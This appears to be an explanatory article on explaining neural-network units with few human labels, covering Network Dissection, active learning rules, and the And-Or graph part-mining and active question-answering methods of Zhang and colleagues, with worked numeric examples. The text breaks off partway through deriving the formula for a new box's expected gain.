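# Asking people targeted questions to explain neural network features from few labels

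## What it means to explain a unit, and why labels run short

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. One common approach is to take a small part of the network, find the inputs that activate it, and describe those inputs in ordinary words, such as "dogs' heads". The description often misses some of those inputs. A few methods look for the missed inputs, ask a person a few chosen questions about them, and use the answers to extend the description. The central example is a system for image networks that Zhang, Cao, Wu and Zhu published in 2017.

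### Filters, feature maps and units

Much of this work concerns convolutional neural networks, the dominant type of image-recognition network in the 2010s. Such a network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, usually replacing a negative total with zero. The result, called an activation, is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter and small or zero elsewhere. The network repeats this at every position in the image to produce a grid of activations, the filter's feature map. Each layer applies many filters side by side, and the next layer applies its own filters to their feature maps. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later layers can respond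 to combinations of these, such as a wheel or an eye.

An activation's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. With three-by-three filters that move one pixel at a time, the receptive field is three by three pixels in the first layer and five by five in the second, and it keeps growing with depth. In their survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) note that the region that actually drives an activation is smaller than the receptive field calculated this way.

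A unit is any single element of a network whose activation we can measure for a given input, such as one position in a feature map. Zhang and Zhu estimate that a layer may have hundreds of filters and each feature map hundreds of units, which adds up to tens of millions of units across the images and layers that an explanation has to cover. Some authors instead use "unit" for a whole filter. This leaves fewer units to explain, but each is harder to describe because one filter often responds to a mixture of patterns, such as an animal's head and its tail.

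Researchers also study the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of entries from a large dictionary, with only a few entries active for any one input. Each entry, or feature, has its own activation, so it counts as a unit. Researchers hope that a feature will match one recognisable thing more often than an ordinary neuron does.

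### What an explanation claims

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats an explanation as a human-understandable approximation of the function that maps an input to the unit's activation. It should tell a reader which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) interprets an explanation more strictly, as a claim that the unit activates on all and only the inputs that the explanation describes.

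An explanation can be too specific or too generic. "Black cat" is too specific for a unit that activates on all cats, and "animal" is too generic for a unit that activates only on dogs. The following table shows both errors on ten invented images, with unit A as the cat unit and unit B as the dog unit.

| Image | Unit A activates | "Black cat" applies | Unit B activates | "Animal" applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
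| 1. Black cat on a sofa | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2. Black cat in a garden | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3. Ginger cat | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4. White cat | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5. Poodle | no | no | yes | yes |
| 6. Sheepdog | no | no | yes | yes |
| 7. Horse | no | no | no | yes |
| 8. Sparrow | no | no | no | yes |
| 9. Bicycle | no | no | no | no |
| 10. Kettle | no | no | no | no |

Two fractions measure the errors:

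- precision = (inputs that fit the explanation and activate the unit) / (inputs that fit the explanation)
- recall = (inputs that fit the explanation and activate the unit) / (inputs that activate the unit)

"Black cat" fits two images and unit A activates on both, so its precision is 2/2 = 1. But the unit activates on four images in total, so recall is only 2/4 = 0.5. "Animal" fits eight images and unit B activates on only two of them, so its precision is 2/8 = 0.25. Unit B activates on no other images, so recall is 2/2 = 1. The labels "cat" for unit A and "dog" for unit B would score 1 on both measures.

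Images 3 and 4 are coverage failures, inputs on which the network responds in a way the current explanation does not account for. These failures are easy to miss. If the two black cats produce unit A's strongest activations, a person who sees only those images will write "black cat" and have no reason to doubt it. Looking at unit B's strongest activations also won't reveal that "animal" is too broad, because every image that activates the unit does show an animal. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the usual check, in which paid raters see only the top-activating inputs, measures only recall, and they devised tests to show which scores catch both errors.

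Names for the two measures vary. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) uses "recall" for how often a neuron activates on inputs that carry its label, which the definitions above call precision. Its argument is still the same: one must check how the neuron responds to all other inputs as well as the labelled ones. For example, in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), a neuron labelled "pillow" responded to 98% of the pillow images in the test but also to 61% of all the other images.

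Explanations of neurons in language models show both errors as well. Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, choosing only from the small group that GPT-4 itself had scored highest. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", activated for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

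### Network Dissection and the cost of its labels

The direct way to find a good explanation is to label everything and look for the best match. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for convolutional networks in *Network Dissection*, treating each whole filter as a unit. They assembled images in which people had marked the locations of many concepts, recorded every filter's activations on those images, and measured how well each filter's active regions overlapped with each concept.

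For each filter, the method sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over all positions in all images. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold. The score for a concept is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the active region and the concept's outline, divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over the image set. If we counted images instead of pixels, "black cat" in the table above would score 2/4 and "animal" 2/8, so this measure penalises both errors. The method labels the filter with the highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04. This cutoff is low, but Bau and colleagues report that their qualitative results do not depend on its exact value.

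All of this depends on the labels. The image set, Broden, merges five existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to object parts and whole scenes. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) reports that it has over 60,000 images. Most of them are labelled down to the individual pixel, which takes the most work. Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues estimated in *What's the Point* (2015) that outlining every object from a list of just 20 classes takes a worker 239.7 seconds per image. At that rate, 60,000 images would take about 4,000 hours, and the labels would cover only about a sixtieth as many concepts as Broden does. Street scenes take even longer. *Block Annotation* (2020) reports 1.5 hours of expert effort for each image in Cityscapes, a well-known street-scene collection.

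This effort does not make the labels completely consistent. One of Broden's main sources is ADE20K, a set of 25,000 images that a single expert outlined by hand. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) asked this expert to redo 61 of the images after six months, and 82.4% of the pixels received the same label as before. Two outside annotators who labelled 20 of the images disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels, largely because they outlined fewer objects. The list of concepts also kept growing, and even late in the work the expert met a new class of object about once in every 300 outlines.

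Network Dissection can only choose among the concepts in its label set, Broden. Bau and colleagues note that a unit will score badly if it matches a recognisable concept missing from Broden. It then gets either no label or the nearest one available. Their comparison with human descriptions gives an idea of how often this happens. Raters saw 15 image patches per filter and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, they accepted Network Dissection's labels for 71% of the interpretable filters and descriptions written by people for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result there to Broden's colours and textures, which matched only a minority of the filters well.

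In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe a filter labeled "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". They treat these as different descriptions of the same concept. The filter could also respond to stripes in general, with "crosswalk" being the closest label in the vocabulary. The overlap score alone does not show which interpretation is correct.

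Later work has relaxed the dependence on hand-drawn outlines. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) still list the need for human-annotated concepts as a main limitation of this line of research, and they replace the annotators with a segmentation model that can outline whatever concepts a user types in. On 512 neurons of a scene-recognition network, explanations based on the model's outlines matched the neurons' activations about as well as those based on human outlines. For the range of highest activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model and 0.070 with human labels. This removes much of the drawing, but the user must still supply the list of concepts, and an explanation cannot include a concept missing from that list, just as it could not include one missing from Broden.

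Human judgement is expensive even when people only have to check an existing explanation. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculate that having three raters judge every image in their data set for one neuron and one proposed explanation would cost around $600.

### Cheaper labels and better-chosen ones

Weak supervision means learning a detailed target from labels that are fewer or coarser than the target. For example, boxes around whole sheep are weak supervision for finding sheep's heads, because they narrow the search but do not mark any head. *PCAMs* (2020) reports that the most common weak labels for assigning a class to every pixel are lists of what each image contains, and that networks trained on these lists are still much less accurate than networks trained on full outlines.

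The savings are still considerable. Bearman and colleagues report that such a list takes 20.0 seconds per image with 20 possible classes, or 22.1 seconds if the worker also clicks once on each class present. In their experiments, adding these clicks and an automatic estimate of which pixels belong to any object raised the mean IoU by 12.9 percentage points over lists alone. For the same total labelling time, networks trained on clicks also did better than networks trained on full outlines, because the clicks covered many more images.

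Weak supervision changes what a person marks but does not by itself determine which images the person should see. Active learning addresses that choice by having the algorithm select the examples that people label. The algorithm typically starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones, trains a model, selects the next example, obtains its label and repeats.

The simplest selection rule is uncertainty. If a model must decide whether a patch shows a head, *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2018) explains, the algorithm picks the patch whose predicted probability is nearest to 0.5. With more than two classes there are several versions of the rule, and *Quantum Active Learning* (2024) covers the common ones. Writing P(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to label y on example x, the algorithm may select the example with

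- the lowest top probability, max P(y|x) (least confidence);
- the smallest gap between the two most probable labels (margin);
- the highest entropy, −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels.

These rules can disagree. If one example has probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the margin rule selects the first because its top two probabilities are tied, while the other two rules select the second because its probability is more spread out.

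Uncertainty has a known weakness, namely that the most puzzling example in a pool is often an oddity, such as a blurred or mislabelled photograph, and its label teaches the model little about the rest. One alternative is to select for expected change to the model. The idea, as *Subspace Clustering with Active Learning* (2019) describes it, is that the examples most worth labelling are those whose labels could alter the model a great deal. As the answer is not known in advance, the algorithm works out the change that each possible answer would bring and averages these, weighting each by its current probability:

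expected change(x) = Σ P(y|x) × (size of the change if the answer is y)

Another remedy is to prefer typical examples, which have many near neighbours in the pool. *ALdataset* (2020), a benchmark of selection methods, describes a rule that weights each example's uncertainty by its average similarity to the whole pool. Typicality alone is not enough because, according to *A Survey on Deep Active Learning* (2024), it tends to miss the borderline cases that matter most to the model's decisions.

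How to balance these rules depends on the budget. In the *ALdataset* comparison, most methods that favour typical examples did better while labels were scarce, and methods that favour informative ones usually overtook them later. This suggests giving typicality considerable weight when a person will answer only a few questions. However, *Active Learning* (2020), a review, states that selecting representative examples takes many more queries than selecting by uncertainty. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully, and both come from training classifiers, not from explaining units.

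Explaining units differs from that setting because the network is already trained, and computing its activations on a large pool of unlabelled images takes only computing time. The And-Or graph of Zhang and colleagues, a hierarchy that combines alternative appearances of an object part, builds on these activations. Only a person can connect the activations to concepts that people recognise. If that person is willing to answer a few dozen questions, the problem is to decide which images to ask about, and what to ask, so that each answer accounts for as many as possible of the inputs that the current explanation fails to cover.

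## Building an explanation from a handful of labelled parts (2016)

A method that asks people about the gaps in an explanation needs an explanation to start from. In *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, first released in 2016, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed how to build one for an object part, such as a sheep's head, from as few as three hand-drawn boxes. The explanation is a graph that links the named part to thousands of units in a network that has only learned to recognise whole objects. Their question-asking system of 2017 extends the same kind of graph.

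### One filter for each part

Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had tried the simpler approach of finding a single filter that could represent each part. They took a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, and applied it without further training to CUB200-2011, a set of 11,788 bird photographs in which people had marked the positions of parts such as the beak and the tail.

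The layer they used has 256 filters, each with a feature map of 36 units. To find where a filter was responding in an image, they added up its 36 activations and calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the total. The most influential pixels tend to form clusters, and the centre of the most prominent cluster served as the filter's position in that image. For each part, they then chose the filter whose positions lay closest to the marked ones:

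chosen filter = the k that minimises Σᵢ ‖μᵢₖ − zᵢ‖²

Here μᵢₖ is the position of filter k in training image i, and zᵢ is the position of the part that a person marked in that image.

On new images, the chosen filters missed the true positions by an average of 0.16 times the diagonal of the box around the bird. An earlier method, part transfer, missed by 0.18. The filters' accuracy came from the broad training on ImageNet. When Simon and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the bird photographs alone, the error rose to 0.36.

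However, the 15 parts shared just five filters. Filter 208 was the best match for eight of them: the beak, crown, forehead, throat, nape, breast and both eyes. Filter 171 best matched the belly and both legs, and filter 73 best matched both wings. Only the back and the tail each had a separate filter. Since a filter has one position per image, this method puts a bird's beak and its nape at the same point. "Beak" is therefore a poor explanation of filter 208, which seems to respond to the head area in general.

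Such mixtures are unsurprising, because the network learned only to tell object classes apart, and nothing in that training pushes a filter to respond to only one part that people have a name for.

Conversely, one part can be spread over several filters. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used the filters of AlexNet as detectors for 105 object parts. They scored each detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the last convolutional layer, the best single filter for each part scored 19.0 on average. An automatic search for the best combination of filters raised this to 24.2, using about 19 filters per part. Using all 256 filters gave only 9.2, because the irrelevant ones added false alarms. So a good part detector needs several filters, and a person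 or an algorithm has to select them.

Simon and Rodner made the selection without part labels in *Neural Activation Constellations* (2015). Each filter proposes one position per image, and their method learns a model of the object's parts from these proposals. But a region found this way may not match anything that people would call a part. Zhang, Cao and colleagues state in *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering* (2018) that there was no reliable way to distinguish, without supervision, meaningful parts from other divisions of an object. Some parts, such as the abdomen, have no visible boundary.

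### Four layers between a name and the units

The 2016 method works with latent patterns. Each is a square region of one filter's feature map, about a third of the map's width and height. If a filter responds to both the muzzle and the tail of a sheep, a latent pattern covering only the part of the map where the muzzle usually falls will respond to the muzzle but not the tail. This requires positions in the feature map to correspond roughly to positions on the animal, so Zhang and colleagues first crop each image to the object and resize it.

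They organise the patterns in an And-Or graph, a hierarchy in which OR nodes choose among alternatives and AND nodes combine components. Earlier researchers built such graphs from hand-designed image features, such as edges. This graph has four layers, shown here with the average size of the graphs in the paper.

| Layer | Type of node | Example | Average number of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Semantic part | OR | a sheep's head | 3 part templates |
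| 2. Part template | AND | a white head seen from the side | 4,576 latent patterns |
| 3. Latent pattern | OR | a region of one feature map that responds near the corner of the nose | 136 units |
| 4. Unit | none | one position in that feature map | none |

People supply the top two layers by naming the part, deciding which of its appearances need separate templates, and drawing at least one box for each template. A program finds the layers below. Some of the patterns it finds lie outside the part, because a neighbouring region can also help to locate the part, as the neck does for the head.

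Three templates with 4,576 patterns each make almost 14,000 patterns, all built from as few as three boxes. That is too many for anyone to read through. The graph explains a unit by linking it to a named part and to one appearance of that part, and most individual patterns have no description in words.

### Scoring an image

To find the head in a new image, the program runs the network once and then scores the graph from the bottom up. The score of a unit is a sum of three terms:

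- response: 1.5 times the unit's normalised activation, or −4.5 if the unit is not active;
- position: −1/3 times the squared distance between the unit and the centre of the pattern's region;
- spacing: a penalty if the unit's distance and direction from nearby patterns in the next layer up differ from the usual ones.

The spacing term is the reason why the program scores the upper layers of the network before the lower ones.

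An OR node takes the score and position of its best child. There are two kinds of OR node: latent patterns, which each select one unit from their region, and the semantic part, which selects one template.

An AND node adds up its children's scores and subtracts a penalty when their positions disagree. Each pattern has a usual offset from the part, so its position in an image implies a position for the part. For instance, if the eye normally lies slightly above and to the left of the centre of the head, finding the eye indicates where the centre should be. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, describe this as the patterns voting on where the part is. Writing q for the position that a pattern implies and p for the position that the template finally adopts, the rule is

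S(template) = max over p of Σ [S(pattern) − λ · min(‖q − p‖², d²)]

where the sum runs over the template's patterns. The paper sets λ to 5 and d to 37 pixels. The limit d² caps the penalty, so one stray pattern cannot drag the part far from where the others place it.

This example uses a photograph of a sheep seen from the side and a graph with two templates of three patterns each. All the scores are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, positions are squares on a grid, λ is 1 and the penalty is capped at 4.

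The program starts with the units. Suppose the eye pattern of the side-view template has three units in its region. The first has a response term of 7 but loses 4 because it is far from the centre, so it scores 3. The second has a response term of 6 and loses only 1, so it scores 5. The third is inactive and scores −4.5 or less. The pattern takes the second unit and its score of 5. Adding the usual offset to this unit's position puts the centre of the head in column 4, row 3.

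The next table gives the results for all six patterns. The last column shows the penalty at the position where each template's total is highest.

| Template | Pattern | Score | Implied position of the head (column, row) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | eye | 5 | (4, 3) | 0 |
| Side view | muzzle | 4 | (4, 3) | 0 |
| Side view | neck | 3 | (5, 3) | 1 |
| Front view | left eye | 6 | (4, 3) | 1 |
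| Front view | right eye | 5 | (8, 3) | 4 |
| Front view | nose | 3 | (4, 5) | 1 |

The side-view template scores highest at (4, 3), where two patterns agree exactly and the third is one square away. Its total is 5 + 4 + 3 − 1 = 11. The front-view template scores highest at (4, 4), halfway between the positions implied by the left eye and the nose. The right eye is four columns and one row away, a squared distance of 17, but the cap limits the penalty to 4. The total is 6 + 5 + 3 − 6 = 8.

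The patterns of the front view scored higher on their own, 14 against 12, but they do not fit together as one head, so the top node selects the side view and places the head at (4, 3). The program draws a box there, using the average size of the boxes that people drew for that template. Following the winning choices back down the graph gives one template, its three patterns and one unit for each pattern. These are the units that the graph associates with the head in this photograph.

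### Mining the latent patterns

The scoring rules apply only once the patterns have been found. Finding them is the main work of building the graph, and Zhang and colleagues reduce it to a ranking. To define a pattern, they choose a filter and the centre of a region in that filter's feature map. The usual offset is then the average position of the template's boxes minus the centre of the region.

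For each template, the program lists every possible pattern in the layers it uses, trying all the filters and sampling positions across their feature maps. It then gives each candidate a score:

Score(pattern) = A + 5 × (B − 0.4 × D²)

- A is the candidate's average score on the images with a box for this template, minus the penalty for any gap between the position it implies for the part and the centre of the box.
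- B is the average of the response and position terms over all the images of the category, nearly all of which have no part box.
- D is the distance between the pattern and the part.

A favours patterns that help to find the part in the labelled images. B favours patterns that appear regularly, and in roughly the same place, in other animals of the same kind. The penalty on D favours patterns near the part, which the paper treats as more reliable. An invented example with three candidate patterns for a sheep's head shows why all three terms are necessary. In the example, the only sheep with a box happens to wear a yellow ear tag.

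| Candidate responds to | A | B | 0.4 × D² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear tag | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Eye | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 23.5 |
| Tail | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 |

The ear tag would rank first on the labelled image alone, but its average over the whole category is low because the other sheep rarely have one. Without the distance penalty, the tail would rank first, with 6 + 5 × 4.5 = 28.5 against 26 for the eye, because tails are also common among the sheep.

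The program keeps the highest-ranked candidates in each layer. Ranking is enough because Zhang and colleagues want to maximise the sum of the selected patterns' scores. When several candidates from one filter lie close together, the program keeps only the best of them, so that the graph doesn't fill up with near-copies. The more steeply the scores fall with rank, the fewer patterns the layer contributes.

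### Why a few boxes can be enough

Training a detector on three boxes would normally fail, because training adjusts a very large number of weights and, with so few examples, can fit incidental details of those images, such as the ear tag. The 2016 method leaves the weights unchanged. It uses the boxes only to help select patterns that the network has already formed from many other images, then uses unlabelled images of the category to help reject accidental matches. Zhang and colleagues state in the later journal version that one to three boxes per template are enough. In their example, a box on one tiger's head leads to patterns for tigers' heads in general, because the network learned those patterns from many tigers.

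Freezing the weights also lets people add a graph for the legs later without affecting the graph for the head. Retraining the network for the legs could change the units that the head graph depends on.

"Three annotations" is a fair count of the part labels, but the method also relies on a much larger supply of labels for whole objects. Zhang and colleagues start from VGG-16, an image network trained on 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs. For each animal category, they train it further to separate images of that animal from background, then freeze it. The resulting graph describes this adjusted network, not the original VGG-16. The method also needs images cropped to the object. In the journal version, they argue that most image collections already have boxes around objects, while few have boxes around parts, and that nobody can label every part a future application might need.

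### What the method assumes about the network

If no units in the network respond consistently near a part, the boxes have nothing to select. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that such units exist, writing that a network trained on a category's objects may have encoded most of what is needed to recognise their appearance. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested a closely related claim and found that it holds for some parts and fails for many.

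They tested the network under favorable conditions. They fine-tuned AlexNet to detect objects, showed it only images cropped to an object, and evaluated it on the same images it had trained on. They also fitted a correction to each filter that shifted and resized its responses to match the part's true box. Without this correction, the average precision of the best single filters fell from 19.0 to 6.1. Even under these conditions, only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision of 30, the minimum they chose for a usable detector.

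Larger parts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's relative size and its score. The best combinations of filters scored 72.3 for a horse's torso and 59.1 for a cat's head, but 6.6 for a horse's ear and 2.6 for a person's foot. Some small parts, such as bicycle wheels, scored well because they are very useful for recognising the object.

The results are better if false alarms are ignored. For 71 of the parts, some combination of filters responded to more than half of all instances. In many cases, the filters therefore respond to the part but also to other things. Latent patterns suit these cases because they discard a filter's responses outside one region. For the remaining 34 parts, even the best combination found no more than half of the instances, so choosing regions within the same filters would probably not help much.

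People judging the filters by eye reached a similar conclusion. For each class of object, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues showed them the ten images that activated a filter most and asked whether the highlighted regions had anything in common. On average, 7% of the filters matched a part and about 10% matched something else, such as a colour or a group of parts. Most matched nothing the annotators could name. But among the filters that contributed most to recognising a class, 40% matched a part. This may be why earlier researchers, who had looked at a few striking examples, had the impression that part detectors were common.

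These results do not transfer exactly to the And-Or graph. AlexNet is smaller than VGG-16, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note that parts emerge more strongly in the later layers of deeper networks. They also tested whole filters from one layer at a time, while the graph combines regions from nine layers. Still, the parts that emerged most clearly in their study include heads and torsos, two of the three kinds of part used in the 2016 experiments.

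### The 2016 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately the graphs locate parts in new images. They used six kinds of animal from the PASCAL VOC Part collection, 30 from ImageNet, and the bird photographs of CUB200-2011, which they treated as a single category. The target parts were heads and torsos in PASCAL, heads and front legs in ImageNet, and foreheads and backs in the birds. They drew the part boxes for ImageNet themselves.

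Each part had three templates. Each template had one box in the first experiment and four in the second, for a total of three and twelve boxes per part. Nine other methods learned from the same part boxes, including Fast-RCNN (a neural detector that adjusts its weights to the boxes), several older part models that do not learn their features with a neural network, and the single-filter method of Simon and colleagues. All methods received test images already cropped to the animal, so the results do not measure how well they find the animal in an image.

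There were two main measures. The centre measure counts a prediction as correct if the predicted centre falls inside the true box. The overlap measure is stricter and requires an IoU of at least 0.5 between the predicted and true boxes. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the best competing method in each case.

| Part | Boxes | Centre: And-Or graph | Centre: best other | Overlap: And-Or graph | Overlap: best other |
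|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL heads | 3 | 73.0 | 35.3 | 29.2 | 15.5 |
| PASCAL heads | 12 | 75.1 | 54.5 | 34.6 | 31.3 |
| PASCAL torsos | 3 | 87.7 | 68.6 | 50.7 | 40.0 |
| PASCAL torsos | 12 | 88.5 | 78.4 | 59.5 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet heads | 3 | 83.2 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 31.9 |
| ImageNet front legs | 3 | 71.2 | 40.6 | 23.2 | 10.9 |

The paper's summary claims an improvement of 13% to 107% in predicting the centre. These gains are relative and match the smallest and largest ratios in the table, where 88.5 is 13% more than 78.4 and 73.0 is 107% more than 35.3.

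The graph's advantage is largest with three boxes, where the competing methods have very little to learn from. With twelve, Fast-RCNN narrows the gap considerably, and on the overlap measure it nearly matches the graph, finding 53.6% of the ImageNet heads against the graph's 55.0%. One likely reason is that the graph uses a fixed box size for each template instead of fitting the box to each animal. Zhang and colleagues consider the centre measure fairer, since many parts have no clear edge.

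The benefit of extra boxes also depends on the measure. Going from three boxes to twelve improved the graph's centre predictions by only 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and the paper concludes that three boxes had already found most of the relevant units. On the overlap measure, the same change raised the result for ImageNet heads from 40.1% to 55.0%. Part of this gain may come from a better estimate of the box size, which depends on a single animal when there is only one box per template. The claim that three boxes are nearly enough is therefore well supported for finding the centre of a part, but much less so for finding its extent.

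On the bird photographs, the error was the distance between the predicted and true positions, again divided by the diagonal of the bird's box. For the forehead, the graph's average error was 0.112 with three boxes and 0.076 with twelve, while the lowest errors among the other methods were 0.233 and 0.225. The single-filter method was second best with three boxes, but its error rose to 0.340 with twelve, which suggests that its choice of filter is unreliable with so few examples. Simon and colleagues had reported a forehead error of 0.16 using the marked parts in all their training images. The graph did better with three boxes, although it also used a stronger network that had received extra training on birds.

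Results varied widely between animals. With three boxes, the predicted head centre was correct for 96.7% of hamsters but only 41.1% of lobsters. Twelve boxes raised the lobster figure to 44.7%. Either the network has few consistent patterns for a lobster's head, or three templates do not cover the ways it can appear. More boxes for the same templates would not solve either problem.

For the second problem, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding new templates instead of more boxes for the existing ones. But the 2016 method doesn't help find which templates are missing. The top node always returns its best-fitting template, even when the fit is poor, so a person has to notice when an image, such as a head seen from behind, matches none of them. A low score on such an image suggests that the graph does not account for it, and the 2017 system uses these scores to choose which image to ask about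 next.

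## Choosing which unexplained image to ask about (2017)

The 2017 system of Zhang and colleagues scores all the photographs of a category, picks one to ask about, uses the answer to extend the graph, and then repeats these steps.

A low score can result from either of two problems with the graph. The graph may have no template for an appearance of the part, such as a sheep's head seen from behind, in which case it needs a new one. Or it may have the right template but inaccurate latent patterns, perhaps because the program mined them from one unusual animal, in which case it needs another example for that template. The program has to ask a person which problem it is because the score doesn't distinguish between them.

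### One round of questions

As in the 2016 experiments, each photograph shows a single animal, cropped and resized. A round has five steps:

1. The program uses the current graph to locate the part in every photograph that has no box yet, and records the winning template, the proposed box and the score.
2. For each photograph it has not yet asked about, it predicts how much a new box there would improve the graph. It picks the photograph with the highest prediction.
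3. It shows a person that photograph with the proposed box and template, and asks whether both are right.
4. The person chooses one of five answers and, for three of them, draws the correct box.
5. The program updates the graph if there is a new box, then returns to the first step.

In one of the paper's example questions, the person must judge whether the box marks the head and whether it is a flipped head belonging to template 1. "Flipped" means mirror-reversed, so sheep facing left and sheep facing right can share a template. The 2018 journal version by Zhang and colleagues points out that the questions and answers come from a fixed list and that nobody types free text. The five answers have these effects:

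| Answer | The person's judgement | What the person adds | What the program changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Template and position are both right | Nothing | Records that the photograph contains the part |
| 2 | Template is right, position is wrong | A box | Refines that template's branch |
| 3 | Template and position are both wrong | A box, the right template and whether the animal is flipped | Refines the branch of the template the person chose |
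| 4 | The part has an appearance that the graph lacks | A box | Grows a branch for a new template |
| 5 | The part does not appear | Nothing | Records that the photograph does not contain the part |

Answers 1 and 5 use up a question without producing an annotation, which is why the experiments count the two separately.

To refine a branch, the program repeats its search for latent patterns with one more box. In the earlier example of the sheep with the yellow ear tag, the ear-tag pattern had an average score of 9 on the one image with a box and a final score of 11.5. If the second box is on a sheep without a tag, and no unit in the pattern's region is active, the pattern scores −4.5 or less on that image. Its average falls to at most 2.25 and its final score to at most 4.75, so it is much less likely to stay in the graph.

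Growing a branch uses the same search, starting from a single box. In the experiments on the PASCAL animals, each template had about 3,800 latent patterns regardless of how many boxes people had drawn in total.

None of the answers covers the case where the program puts the box in the right place but picks the wrong one of two existing templates. The person must then either accept the result, which leaves the mistake in the graph, or choose Answer 3 and redraw a box that was already correct.

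Judging templates is also partly subjective. Zhang and colleagues did not train their annotators, and reported that the boundary between two templates was often so vague that either choice was acceptable. An annotator who chooses Answer 4 freely will end up with many templates and about one box for each, while one who prefers Answers 2 and 3 will get fewer templates with more boxes each. Two people who both answer reasonably can therefore produce quite different explanations of the same network.

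### Measuring the mismatch

Predicting which box would help most requires measuring how badly the current graph fits the photographs. Zhang and colleagues compare two probabilities that photograph I contains the part.

P(I) is 1 if a person has confirmed that the part is in the photograph and 0 if a person has chosen Answer 5. For photographs that nobody has been asked about, it is the fraction of the questioned photographs that contained the part. For example, if one of the first ten questions got Answer 5, P(I) is 0.9 for every remaining photograph.

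Q(I) comes from the graph. Writing L(I) for the photograph's score,

Q(I) = exp(β · L(I)) / Z

where β and Z are constants that turn scores into probabilities. A higher score means a higher probability.

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. Averaged over N photographs, it is

KL = (1/N) Σ [P(I) · log(P(I)/Q(I)) + (1 − P(I)) · log((1 − P(I))/(1 − Q(I)))]

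The first term covers the case where the part is present, and the second covers the case where it is absent. If P and Q agree everywhere, the divergence is zero. If P is 1, a photograph adds 0.69 to the sum when Q is 0.5 and 2.30 when Q is 0.1. The largest contributions therefore come from photographs that almost certainly contain a head but where the graph's best match for one is poor.

### Predicting what a new box would do

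The exact effect of a box on photograph x is unknown until someone draws it and the program rebuilds the graph. Doing this for every candidate would require the labeling that the method is meant to avoid, so Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions.

They assume that the box would raise the score of x to the average score of the photographs that already have boxes. The predicted rise is what we can call the score gap:

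gap(x) = (mean score of photographs with boxes) − L(x)

They also assume that similar photographs would benefit, by an amount that shrinks with their distance from x:

rise(I) = gap(x) · exp(−α · d(I, x))

They set α to 4, which they say gave the best performance, though they give no figures for other values.

The distance d between two photographs is one minus the cosine similarity of their activations in the network's last convolutional layer, with more weight given to units that score well on average across the category. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two lists of numbers, regardless of their overall size. The activations are never negative, so d runs from 0, for two photographs that activate the units in the same proportions, to 1, for two that have no active unit in common. With α = 4, a photograph at distance 0.1 receives 67% of the rise, one at 0.5 receives 14% and one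 at 1 receives about 2%.

As an exception, the program can treat the distance between two photographs as infinite if the graph currently assigns them to different templates, so neither benefits from a box on the other. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved the results.

We can now work out how far the divergence should fall. P stays fixed in this prediction, so the terms that contain only P cancel when we subtract the divergence after the new box from the divergence before it. Zhang and colleagues also drop the term for absent parts, because most photographs of an animal do show its head. With Q′ for the predicted probability after the box, this leaves

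gain(x) = (1/N) Σ P(I) · log(Q′(I)/Q(I))

Both probabilities are exponentials of scores divided by the same Z, so Z cancels and the logarithm is simply β · rise(I). Inserting the formula for the rise gives

gain(x) = (β/N) · gap(x) · Σ P(I) · exp(−4 · d(I, x))

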